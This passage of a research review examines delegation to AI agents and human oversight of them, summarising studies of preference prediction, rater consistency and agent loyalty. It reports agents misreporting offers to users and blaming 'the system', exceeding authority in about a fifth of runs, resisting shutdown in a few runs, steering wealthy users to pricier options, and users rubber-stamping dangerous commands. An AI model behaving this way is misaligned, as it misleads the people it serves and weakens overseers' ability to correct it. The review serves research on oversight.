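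Most of the gap came from people whose choices break the standard theory of choice under risk, in a way the economist Maurice Allais described in 1953. Suppose someone prefers $30 for certain to an 80% chance of $45, but prefers a 20% chance of $45 to a 25% chance of $30. The second pair of lotteries is the first with both chances divided by four. Expected utility theory multiplies the value of each prize by its probability, so this division can't change which lottery is better. People who switch seem to give extra weight to certainty.

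The 13 problems gave each person four opportunities to show a reversal of this general kind, in either direction. A quarter of people showed none. Ellis and Huang's regression implies these accuracies:

| Reversals | Agent given choices | Agent given prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78% | 77% |
| 2 | 73% | 69% |
| 4 | 68% | 61% |

In one possible interpretation, which Ellis and Huang offer, someone who follows expected utility theory has to explain only how much they value different sums of money, while someone who doesn't may also have to explain how they treat probabilities. Few people could explain that, although their choices reflect it anyway. Careless choosing would also produce reversals and make a person harder to predict from any information, but it doesn't obviously explain why predictions based on the prompts worsen more.

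### Choosing between the two sources, or using both

Before the new choices, each person also decided whether an agent should get their choices or their prompt. The choices worked better for 46% of people and the prompt for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. Leaving out the ties, 56% of people picked the better agent, which is not significantly different from guessing. Most people (82%) picked an agent they expected to do at least as well as the other, so their mistakes came mainly from wrong expectations.

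That finding is less negative than it sounds. It comes from about 200 people, so the true rate could be anywhere from 49% to 63%. An agent that wins by one decision in 13 may also have won by luck, which nobody could have foreseen.

An agent could also use both the choices and the prompt. The predictions from these two sources conflicted in 25% of cases. When they did, a copy of Claude that saw both sources sided with the prompt 67% of the time, and GPT-5.4 did so 49% of the time. Yet the three-point gap in accuracy implies that the choices gave the right answer in about 57% of Claude's conflicts, so Claude favoured the less accurate source.

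Asking the person about those conflicts would be more accurate than relying on either source. If people answered as they would have chosen, asking about these conflicts, which arise in a quarter of decisions, would raise accuracy from 74% to about 85%. Asking about a random quarter would raise it only to about 80%. Ellis and Huang did not test this, but their figures suggest that a conflict between what people say and what they have chosen is a good reason to ask.

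### People expect an AI to choose as they would

People also misjudge what an AI system will do when they give it no information about themselves. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2026) reports a January 2025 experiment with 300 US adults. Participants first made nine real-money decisions about risk, patience, generosity and strategy. They then predicted GPT-4o's average answer when it made such decisions for an unnamed user, and earned 10 cents for each prediction within 10% of that average.

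| Decision | People's average | Their prediction for GPT-4o | GPT-4o's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens given to a stranger, out of 100 | 27 | 32 | 49 |
| The same, if the stranger gets double | 29 | 33 | 64 |
| Tokens bet, out of 100, on a 35% chance of tripling them | 32 | 36 | 12 |
| Tokens wanted in 60 days instead of 150 in 30 days | 300 | 282 | 175 |

In every problem, the average prediction was much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. He and colleagues summarise this with r, the share of the system's bias that people foresee. This share is 0 if people expect the system to choose like an average person and 1 if they predict its choices perfectly. The paper's estimates of r range from 0.08 to 0.20. Even these may be too high, because the formula counts any departure from the human average as foresight. In the betting problem, for example, people expected GPT-4o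 to bet more than they themselves did, but it bet far less.

Participants also projected their personal tastes onto the system. For every 10 tokens more that one participant gave away than another, their prediction of how much GPT-4o would give was 3.5 tokens higher on average. The same pattern appeared in a giving problem that participants hadn't faced themselves, so they weren't just repeating an earlier answer. Regular users of AI did no better. GPT-4o gave the same answers whoever was predicting them, though a person's own choice is a reasonable clue if they have nothing else to go on.

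In a second experiment, 300 other people predicted what fellow participants would choose. They projected their own tastes about as strongly, but their average predictions were much more accurate.

He and colleagues then model what these mistakes do to delegation. The best action is ω + θ, where ω stands for the facts of the case and θ for how far the person's taste differs from the average. The AI system knows the facts but not the person, and takes the action ω + b. With squared losses, and a bias that averages zero across problems, delegating really costs b² + θ². The person believes that it costs

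r²b² + (1 − ρ)²θ²,

where ρ measures how strongly they project their own taste onto the system. They can instead act without studying the facts, for an expected loss of σ², or pay a cost c to learn them. They delegate if the believed loss is lower than both.

Suppose σ = 1, the person has average tastes, and r = 0.5. The person expects a system with a bias of 2.1 to cause a loss of 1.05² = 1.10. Acting without the facts causes a loss of only 1, so they don't use the system. If developers reduce the bias to 1.9, the expected loss appears to be 0.90, and the person delegates whenever learning the facts would mean a larger loss than that. But the real loss from delegating is 1.9² = 3.61. Better alignment has left the person worse off by leading them to trust a system that is still too biased.

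Projection can have a similarly odd effect, leaving a person with more unusual tastes better off. If the system has no bias and ρ = 0.5, someone whose taste differs from the average by 1.9 will sometimes delegate, and will lose 3.61 when they do. Someone who differs by 2.1 never delegates and loses at most 1.

The experiment measured people's predictions but not whether they delegated, so the excess delegation is inferred from the theoretical model. GPT-4o also had to answer immediately, without reasoning or any information about the user. He and colleagues accept that newer models may behave more as people expect, but they think people will keep projecting their own tastes onto an AI system, however well aligned it is.

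### Skill at instructing an agent

Researchers can give everyone in a bargaining task the same goal, so differences in the results can't come from differences in what people want. In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), Imas, Lee and Misra asked people to write instructions for AI agents that would haggle over a used Toyota. The seller could trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, which left $4,000 to divide. Each participant wrote instructions for both roles, could test them in simulated negotiations, and earned a bigger bonus the more their agents gained.

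The agents' results varied at least as much as those of people negotiating in person, although they should have differed only by chance if the agents had simply pursued the goal. Personal characteristics of the people instructing the agents, such as gender and personality, explained about 17% of the variation, even though the agents had no information about these people. The wording of the instructions explained about 63%. Using better models made little difference. Imas and colleagues call the ability to get an agent to pursue one's goal "machine fluency", and warn that it could become a new source of inequality.

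Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) found almost the reverse. Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees for less than ten minutes each, and agents then bought and sold their belongings without consulting them. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on sales or prices once Anthropic accounted for the seller's asking price. But for the same item, agents running on Claude Opus 4.5 got $2.68 more as sellers and paid $2.45 less as buyers than agents running on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The median price was $12.

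The two studies may not conflict. Imas and colleagues' participants wrote whole strategies, while Anthropic looked at one feature of the instructions and compared its strongest model at the time with its smallest. People in Anthropic's study also failed to notice which agent had served them better. Twenty-eight of them had the stronger model as their agent in one market and the weaker model in a comparable one. Of these, 17 preferred the stronger model's results and 11 the weaker model's, a split that could easily arise by chance.

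### Preferring an adviser to a delegate

The model by He and colleagues predicts that people will delegate too much, but people in a negotiation experiment were reluctant to delegate at all. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 243 people trade coloured chips in groups of three, using a game that Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) designed in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*. Green chips are worth 50 cents to everyone, while each player has a private, randomly assigned value for every other colour. If one player values blue chips at 20 cents and another at 90, both can gain by trading.

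Each group played three games, with a different kind of AI help in each. An adviser suggested moves that the player could change, a coach commented on the player's own plan, and a delegate moved without asking. Players could decline the help on any turn, and their bonus depended on their gains. The table compares groups' gains with those of earlier groups without AI, which achieved 54% of the maximum.

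| Kind of help | Players who would choose it again | Change in group's gains, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser | 44% | +0.6 points |
| Coach | 15% | +2.6 points |
| Delegate | 19% | +8.4 points |
| None | 21% | – |

The delegate produced the largest gains, but the evidence for them is weak. The p-value is 0.033 before correcting for the three comparisons and 0.10 after. The groups without AI came from a previous study, so Zhu and colleagues didn't assign people at random to play with or without it. Time pressure also put the adviser and the coach at a disadvantage, because players had 60 seconds per turn and the AI took more than ten seconds to respond.

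Preferring the adviser wasn't clearly a mistake either. Access to a delegate raised an individual player's gains by only 2.8 points, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Other players accepted about as many AI-assisted offers with an adviser as with a delegate, and those offers were about as valuable. The main difference was that offers people made without AI help created 16% more value per trade in the delegate games. Zhu and colleagues think the delegates' good offers improved the market for everyone. If so, a player can benefit from other people's delegates while keeping control.

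### Asking the same rater twice

Past choices and ratings are both less useful if people would answer differently on another day. Developers seldom check for this. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) note in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that in the most widely used datasets, the same person rarely rates the same output twice.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports one of the few direct tests of whether people's stated preferences stay the same over time. Ten people compared pairs of chatbot responses to their own questions, and three days later compared the same pairs again without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. The figure was 74% when they had first called one response much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better.

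These figures imply a limit on how well anyone could predict a rating. If a rater picks the better response with probability p each time, they make the same choice twice with probability p² + (1 − p)². Agreement of 68% corresponds to p = 0.8, since 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. Even a perfect model of such a rater's preferences would therefore match only 80% of their ratings. This estimate is rough because the sample is tiny and the study counted a second answer of "about the same" as a change.

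Ghafouri and colleagues searched two existing datasets for accidental repeats. In PRISM, where people rate chatbot replies on a 100-point scale, ratings by the same person of nearly identical exchanges differed by at least 15 points in 20% of cases. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is, 17% of ratings differed by more than 30 points between requests with the same meaning but different wording. One person gave 100 to one request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to another.

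Such inconsistency shifts the overall results rather than averaging out. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of raters judged requests to be 13 points more harmful on average, and removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of requests. The consistent raters aren't necessarily right, since someone who scores almost everything near 100 will look consistent without having thought about any of it.

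Raters may not remember which response they chose. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to pick the better of two AI responses and then explain why. In a fifth of the trials, the next page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had selected. People did not object in 91% of these 200 trials, and some praised details found only in the rejected response. The page never showed the two responses side by side, so the result may reflect memory more than how firm the preferences were.

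Errors in ratings are also hard to spot after training. When Wu reversed 10% of the labels used to train a reward model, its accuracy on the standard measure fell by only 0.9 points.

Judgements seem steadier when the question is factual or easy. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated the similarity of two AI responses on a five-point scale, and no repeated rating moved by more than one point. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) followed 404 people through at least three sessions of moral dilemmas and found that they changed their answers more on those they considered difficult. A model fitted to one session also predicted the person's later choices less accurately as time passed, which suggests that some of the changes were more than noise.

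*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) treats the developer as a principal who can't see how carefully raters work, and proposes paying raters a bonus for answering duplicated questions consistently. This has the usual weakness of paying for what is easy to measure, since a rater who always picks the longer response would collect the full bonus.

### From lotteries to richer preferences

In Ellis and Huang's experiment, two choices could be as useful as a prompt because a lottery has only prizes and probabilities, and the new lotteries closely resembled the old ones. Everyday decisions usually involve more factors. Ellis and Huang give the example of a traveller who asks for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington and gets one with an extremely long layover. One sentence about layovers in the instructions would have helped, but a record of the traveller's earlier flights wouldn't have if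 none of them had a layover.

Richer preferences also depend on a person's circumstances. In Project Deal, an employee's agent bought him the same model of snowboard he already owned. It had judged his taste well but missed that he probably didn't need a second one.

Ellis and Huang's scoring also assumes that people's later choices show what they want. If someone writes that they want to avoid long shots and then picks one, the agent that followed the prompt counts as wrong. This matters little when the prize is a few dollars. But with spending or diet, people may write instructions because they don't trust their own choices, and Ellis and Huang acknowledge that it is then unclear whether an agent should follow the instructions or the choices.

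The bargaining games avoid this difficulty by assigning people their goals. In the chip game, for example, the screen shows the value of every chip. The games can therefore show how well people instruct an agent and how willing they are to hand over control, but not whether an agent can find out what someone wants.

The main part of *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* comes closer to everyday use. Its 87 participants compared two answers to questions they had asked ChatGPT, one written with access to facts about their life and tastes and one without. The researchers chose questions where this information changed the answer substantially. Participants preferred the personalised answer 39% of the time and the other answer 42% of the time, and rated the two about equal in the rest. When the researchers told the chatbot to use personal information wherever it could, the figures were 35% for the personalised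 answer and 49% for the other. When they told it to use the information only where it would clearly improve the answer, the figures were 43% and 41%.

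## Tests of whether AI agents serve their principals and ask when unsure

An agent that knows what its principal wants may still do something else. Phelps and Ranson ran the first test of this with language models in *Of Models and Tin Men* (2023). They set up GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as shopping assistants for a customer who had $50,000 and preferred an electric car. The prompt instructed the assistant to act in the customer's best interests but also described it as committed to maximising Shell's profits. The assistant could buy a Tesla for $40,000 or a petrol Porsche for $50,000.

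GPT-4 bought the Porsche in 97% of trials. GPT-3.5 bought it about two-thirds of the time when the prompt said that Shell would see its explanation, and almost never otherwise. Because the prompt told the assistant to favour Shell, the experiment tested which of two principals a model obeys, not whether it has a bias of its own.

In most later work, the agent has a single principal and often deals with other people on that principal's behalf. Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, point out that most training and testing assumes the user is the only person in the conversation, although companies already offer voice agents that phone restaurants for their customers. *Loyal Agents* (2026) presents a way to train agents to protect their principal's interests and private information under pressure from outsiders.

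### Bias, missing information or lack of skill

An agent can fail its principal because it has a different aim, lacks information, or isn't good enough at the task. These causes need different remedies. Asking the principal can supply missing information but won't remove a bias, and a more capable model may pursue the wrong aim more effectively.

An agent may fail because it lacks information, lacks skill or has a bias, and experimenters can often tell which by changing one thing at a time. If the failure disappears when the agent gets full instructions, the cause was missing information. If it disappears in more capable models with the same instructions, the cause was a lack of skill. If it persists after both changes, the cause is probably a bias.

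In supply-chain negotiations, AI agents can fail their principals because they lack skill. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, had nine models bargain over contracts 9,840 times, with the payoff formulas in the prompt. The least capable models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for mid-level models and zero for the best. A firm that uses a weak model could prevent this with an automatic profit check.

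But skill didn't determine who got the better deal. Qwen's most capable model was good at reaching efficient agreements, yet it kept only 27% of the gains when it sold to models from other companies. This looks more like a tendency to concede than a lack of ability, and a check for losses wouldn't catch it.

### Steering by inferred wealth

Many people now give AI agents access to their email and personal details so that the agents can serve them better. *Et Tu, Brute?* (Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this access can work against the user. In about 325,000 runs, agents based on 13 models recommended flights from Denver to Chicago, health insurance plans or PhD programmes in computer science. Each kind of choice had 200 options at fixed prices, so an agent could affect what a user paid only by recommending different options.

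The 32 invented users, all called Alex, covered every combination of five attributes with two values each: finances, job, health, recent life events and neighbourhood. Their requests, such as "I have a meeting in Chicago", did not indicate how wealthy they were.

Eight of the 13 models recommended more expensive options to wealthier users in every kind of choice for which the data were reliable. When Claude Opus 4.8 had access to the user's profile, the flights it recommended to wealthy users cost $198 more on average than those it recommended to users with money troubles, and the insurance cost $284 more a month. For GPT-5.5, the gaps were $92 for flights and $122 a month for insurance. Most of the difference came from steering wealthy users towards more expensive options. Compared with agents that knew nothing about the user, agents with personal information recommended insurance that cost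 $172 more a month for wealthy users and $14 less for those with money troubles.

An agent that recommends a more expensive flight to a wealthy user may have guessed correctly what the user wants, so Priyanshu and colleagues also had users ask for the cheapest option. The gap in flight prices shrank to about $20 for GPT-5 and Opus 4.8, but Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthy users and $128 to the others. The agents rarely mentioned weighing anything besides price, so users would have had little reason to suspect it.

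Gemini's failure looks like a bias. The request had supplied the missing information, and Gemini could evidently find cheap flights, since it recommended them to poorer users. Priyanshu and colleagues suggest that an agent may take "cheapest" to mean the cheapest option that suits what the user can comfortably afford.

A numerical price limit brought the gap close to zero for most of the capable models, though not for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The gap shrinks partly because options below a low limit can't differ much in price. Like Holmström's permitted set, a price limit restricts what a biased agent can do but doesn't remove the bias.

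Agents could learn about a user's wealth from a profile or infer it from emails, such as a quarterly investment report. The table gives the resulting gap in flight prices:

| What the agent could read | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Subject lines of emails | about $0 | about $0 |
| Two emails | $248 | $175 |
| The whole inbox | $59 | $91 |
| The user's profile | $198 | $177 |

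Reading two emails had a larger effect than reading the whole inbox. A likely reason is that agents limited to two emails chose the most revealing ones. In 97% of these runs, Gemini opened both emails about money first.

Privacy controls that blocked the financial part of the profile reduced flight gaps of $92–198 to $17 or less. Blocking other attributes usually left the gap in place and sometimes widened it. With the user's job blocked, GPT-5.5's insurance gap grew from $122 to $171 a month. It is much easier for a user to block one profile field than to block every email that hints at wealth.

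Extra information never hurts in Garber and colleagues' model, where the agent shares the human's goals. Here it can leave the user worse off, because the agent's bias depends on what it knows about the user. But this information doesn't always lead to bias. GPT-5-nano looked up users' finances but made little use of them, and the gap in flight prices was only $13.

The study used invented users with just two levels of wealth, and each conversation had a single turn. Priyanshu and colleagues also didn't test an instruction telling agents not to profile the user, which would be a simple fix if it worked.

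### How agents treat a user who is present

A user who follows the task could correct a biased agent, but only if the agent reports honestly. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) compared negotiations with and without a user in 11,200 runs of seven games, using eight models. When the user was absent, the agent started with a written description of the user's preferences. When the user, played by GPT-5.6 Terra, was present, the agent could consult it privately and needed its consent to the final deal.

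| The user's part | Change in payoff | Runs with misconduct towards the user | Runs with misconduct towards the other side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | – | – | 2.6% |
| Present, but leaves everything to the agent | −0.3% | 8.6% | 3.7% |
| Gives guidance only at the start | +7.0% | 8.8% | 4.1% |
| Takes part throughout | +13.7% | 14.3% | 5.5% |

The gain in payoff came from what the user contributed, and may partly reflect help from a second capable model that could reject bad deals. Misconduct appeared even when the user contributed nothing. The 14.3% figure for misleading the user has no baseline, because an agent can't mislead a user who isn't there. Having a user did increase misconduct towards the other side, and longer negotiations explain only about a third of that increase.

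The most common misconduct towards users was misreporting, for example telling the user that the other side had offered $52 when the offer was $48. In one run with a passive user, the agent announced a counteroffer, accepted the existing offer instead and blamed "the system". Agents also misrepresented users to the other side. One user called a target flexible and told the agent not to invent a stricter limit, but the agent presented the target as non-negotiable.

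Misconduct had almost no correlation with the agent's payoff, so it doesn't look like a bargaining tactic. Many of the misreports could come from a lack of skill at keeping track of two conversations at once. The rate of misconduct towards users was 50% for the small Claude Haiku 4.5, 16% for the more capable Claude Sonnet 5 and under 2% for GPT-5.6 Terra. False claims of urgency are harder to explain as a lack of skill, and may reflect a bias towards closing the deal.

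Whatever the cause, misreporting weakens the case for deference, which depends on the human knowing what an action is worth. When an agent's false report leads a user to approve a deal, the agent has caused the user's mistake.

### Acting beyond the authority given

Suppose a user asks an agent to suggest which emails to delete, and the agent deletes some itself. The user hadn't authorised this, even if the emails were all advertisements. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, measured how often agents take unauthorised actions. They define the agent's authority in each task with a contract that contains the user's instruction, the criteria for completing the task, and a list of actions outside the assignment. An agent exceeds its authority if it takes any action on that list, whether or not the action causes harm.

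One test has 286 tasks, expanded from 44 documented cases of agents overstepping. In one task, the user wants help with a programming error and lets the agent consult a forum but not post there. The test software never blocked forbidden actions, so only the user's words limited what the agent was allowed to do. The agent could always complete the task without overstepping, and it could ask a simulated user questions.

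Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. The rate ranged from 15.4% to 23.7% across the four models. Zhang and colleagues also compared matched pairs of tasks. In some pairs, the forbidden action would cause direct harm to safety or privacy in one version but not the other. Other pairs compared a planted malicious message with an ordinary pressure that agents meet in everyday work. The table gives the share of runs in which each model overstepped:

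| Model | Direct harm | No direct harm | Malicious message | Ordinary pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% | 16.8% | 11.7% | 18.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 16.3% | 16.8% | 17.2% | 25.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 17.9% | 24.4% | 16.5% | 21.6% |
| GLM 5.3 | 21.4% | 25.3% | 24.9% | 28.7% |
| All | 17.9% | 20.8% | 17.6% | 23.5% |

Every model overstepped more often under ordinary pressure than after a malicious message, possibly because developers train models to resist attacks but pay less attention to the limits of ordinary requests. Whether the action would do direct harm made no significant difference overall.

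Lack of skill explains little of the overstepping. Three of the four models completed about 95% of the tasks, and the systems that completed more tasks were no less likely to overstep. More reasoning lowered the rate only from 19.3% to 19.1%. The software that runs the model and gives it tools can matter more. GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped in 13.5% of runs with OpenAI's agent software and 18.9% with Anthropic's.

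Missing information probably explains some of the overstepping. Agents consulted the user before finishing in 32% of runs. They overstepped in 14.0% of those runs and 21.6% of the others, and the difference remained after Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the model, software, reasoning setting and kind of task. Asking may not have caused the difference, because agents may ask more often when a limit is easy to notice. Even if it did, an agent that always asked would still overstep in about one run in seven. Some agents that consulted the user and still overstepped may have asked about something else, and others may have had the information and not acted on it.

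Zhang and colleagues built the tasks around known failures and added pressure to overstep, so the 19.2% isn't an estimate of how often agents overstep in everyday use. But they counted only the listed actions, so they would have missed any other oversteps.

Agents seem to obey an explicit order to stop more reliably. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) reports 63,000 shutdown tests of seven models. Overall rates of non-compliance in three settings were between 0.8% and 3.6%, and the highest rate for any one model in any setting was 11.7%.

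### Do agents ask when instructions leave something out?

Users often leave out details because they don't think of them or assume the agent will work them out. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that vague instructions for managing software systems led coding agents to act on the wrong target or do more than the user intended. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) concludes from a growing number of benchmarks that asking the user recovers part of the performance agents lose when details are missing.

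One of these benchmarks, *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), gives agents shortened versions of 500 reports of software problems and gives a simulated user the full versions. When the prompt required the agent to ask questions, every model solved more problems than it did without asking, up to 74% more. Claude Sonnet 4 did best, reaching 89% of the success rate it had when given the full reports.

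When asking was optional, the models were much worse at deciding whether to ask. Claude Sonnet 4 asked no questions on 44% of the shortened reports when told only that it could ask if anything was unclear. Telling it that questions were critical to success cut this to 18%. Qwen 3 Coder never asked under any prompt. With the strongest encouragement, Llama 3.1 70B asked questions on 94% of the shortened reports but also on 93% of the complete ones, so whether it asked had little to do with whether anything was missing. The Claude Sonnet models reduced the burden on the user by searching the code first and asking only about what they couldn't find there.

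Newer models still have trouble noticing when a task is missing information. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) removes or obscures three to five essential details in each of 300 programming and database tasks. Many of these gaps become apparent only once the agent has started work. With full information, four leading models solved 67–91% of the tasks in at least one of three attempts, but they solved 1–39% when they had to find the gaps and ask about them. The models could evidently do the work, but they lacked information and the skill to notice that it was missing.

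The drop is large partly because an agent must resolve every gap to pass. Claude Opus 4.6, the best model on the database tasks, asked questions about 61% of the gaps. If it had an independent 61% chance of asking about each gap, it would ask about all the gaps in a four-gap task in 14% of attempts (0.61⁴). GPT-5.3-Codex asked questions about 14% of the gaps in the same tasks.

Agents are worst at asking about constraints on what they may do. For *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote versions of 48 tasks that leave out the goal, the context (such as which data source to use) or the constraints. They ran five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, with four kinds of agent software, for 20,160 runs in total. The agents got no answers to their questions. To estimate what answers would have achieved, Huang and colleagues used the same system's average result under full instructions in place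 of the result of each run where an agent asked a question.

| What the instructions leave out | Completes the task | Respects the constraints | Does both | Does both, if questions get answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| The goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| The context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| The constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0% | 3.2% |

An agent without a goal has a reason to ask because it can't get far. But an agent that doesn't know about a constraint can finish the task without noticing that anything is missing, like the robot that knocks over the vase.

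The zero in the last row is somewhat unfair to the agents, since nobody had told them the rules they broke. But when the instructions mentioned the rules ambiguously, agents still broke them in more than half of runs. Answers to the questions they asked would have raised the share of fully successful runs only from 34% to 37%.

Carey's objection to relying on an agent's uncertainty applies here. An agent that never considers that a file might be off limits has no reason to ask before opening it, however willing it is to be corrected. Users can reduce this risk by stating the limits first, as Huang and colleagues recommend.

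Developers can also train agents to ask. Trinh and colleagues trained a model with 32 billion parameters, rewarding it for finding gaps in its tasks and penalizing irrelevant questions. It asked better questions and solved more tasks, and the improvement carried over between programming and database work. But every gap in their tasks prevents the agent from finishing correctly. Nobody has yet shown that such training makes agents ask about limits they can cross and still finish the task.

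## How well people check their agents: usage records and trials

In the off-switch game, the agent defers because it can learn about an action's value from the human's decision. If the person approves without looking, the agent gains nothing by asking, even at the right moment. Usage records now show how often people step in, and several experiments have tested whether they notice problems.

### What usage records show

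Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with the company's models, many of them in Claude Code, its programming agent. At the time, Claude Code asked users to approve each action unless they changed the settings. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. A turn is the work the agent does between one stop and the next. Anthropic interprets the two trends together as people switching from approving every step to watching and intervening. The Decoder, a technology news site, emphasised that experienced users grant the agent much more freedom without intervening much more often.

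The agent stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. On the most complex tasks, it asked more than twice as often as people interrupted, and more than twice as often as it did on the simplest tasks. It offered a choice between approaches in 35% of these stops, and asked for approval of an action in only 11%.

Many interruptions had little to do with oversight either. People supplied missing context or a correction in 32% of them, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons as everyone else, they correct the agent in roughly 3% of turns.

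These records show what people clicked, but not whether they read anything first. Some interruptions may have come too late, and some uninterrupted turns may not have needed correction. The agent may also have asked unnecessary questions and missed the important ones. Users who reach 750 sessions liked the product enough to stay, so they may have differed from other users from the start. They may also take on harder tasks, which would need more correction. Claude itself classified the tasks and the reasons for stopping, because privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the conversations.

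Anthropic also looked at agents that its customers build on its models. People were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because Claude sometimes mistakenly identified human involvement in the records.

### Planting a dangerous command

Users approve 97% of the permission prompts in Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A perfect reviewer would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were safe, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. To test how carefully people check, the company had a research vendor recruit 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command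 in place of the real one.

Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the dangerous command. An automated check, in which a separate model reviews the agent's actions, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Part of that drop could be because people who approve without reading get through more prompts, and so make up more of the testers at that stage.

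We can use these rates in the folder example, where deleting at once is worth 4 on average. If the reviewer approves every good deletion and stops a bad one with probability q, deferring is worth 4 + 4q on average, a gain of 4q.

| Reviewer | Bad actions stopped | Value of deferring | Gain over acting at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect reviewer | 100% | 8 | 4 |
| Automated check | 89% | 7.6 | 3.6 |
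| Tester early in a session | 17% | 4.7 | 0.7 |
| Average tester | 13.6% | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Tester after 50 prompts | 5% | 4.2 | 0.2 |

With the average tester, the agent's incentive to defer falls by seven-eighths, and asking is worthwhile only if the penalty for a question is less than about 0.5. Even this assumes that the tester never refuses good deletions. If the tester refused more than 7% of them, the agent would do better not to ask. After 50 prompts, that limit falls to 2.5%.

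Such approvals also give the agent very little information about what the person wants. The agent starts out 80% sure that the deletion is good. If the reviewer approves all good deletions and 86.4% of bad ones, an approval should raise its confidence only to 82%. But an agent that wrongly assumes people err only 5% of the time would become almost 99% sure. After that one careless approval, it would calculate that asking about a similar folder was no longer worthwhile.

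The testers refused only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the automated check missed. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the check's, they would have refused about 16. Requiring approval from both the testers and the check would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped only slightly, from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Anthropic published these results to support a product decision. The testers in the trial had no code of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than people at work. On the other hand, they knew they were being evaluated, and the commands were clearly dangerous. Records of real sessions show a difference in the same direction. Among sessions that the company's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. But users generally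 chose their mode, so the two groups of sessions may have differed in other ways.

The automated check is weaker against mistakes that agents make on their own. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier test in which the check missed 17% of 52 real cases where an agent had gone further than the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic calls the check an improvement for people who would otherwise skip approvals, but arguably a step backwards for anyone who reviews every action carefully.

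### Confidence without scrutiny

Many mistakes in an agent's work are harder to see than a dangerous command in the prompt. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people Python programming tasks and a coding agent set up to make mistakes in some of them. Some of these mistakes made an automatic test fail. Others were silent, and the code passed every test the participants could rely on. The researchers recorded where people looked and what they did, and asked how confident they were.

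Participants readily spotted defects that caused a visible failure but often missed silent ones while feeling highly confident. Some made only general checks that could not have revealed the problem, and others found evidence of the defect but misread it. A log of a user scrolling, running code and sending follow-up messages would therefore have looked like diligent oversight even if the user had not properly evaluated the work.

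Dissanayake and colleagues had first interviewed 12 regular users of AI, who gave sensible reasons for not checking. They checked less when little was at stake, they were in a hurry, or the system had done well so far. One said they checked the system's work at first but stopped once it had proved itself. Another started checking again only after the AI cited an article that didn't exist.

Under agency theory, people should check an agent less as it proves reliable, because the expected benefit of each check falls. But people seem to rely on visible failures to know when to start checking again. As an agent's mistakes become rarer and less obvious, people get fewer of these reminders, even if the remaining mistakes are just as harmful.

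### When the agent shapes the answer

Even a person who pays attention may not judge independently, because the agent's proposal can influence their judgement. Researchers can measure this by having people make some decisions without help. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), clinicians chose treatments for written cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The researchers randomly assigned each clinician one of several AI advisers and withheld advice on one of the clinician's four cases, also chosen at random.

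The unaided cases show what clinicians choose on their own. The researchers also estimated how good the decisions would have been if clinicians had always followed the AI. That estimate is a useful benchmark for any overseer, because oversight improves decisions only if the results are better than those of always following the agent.

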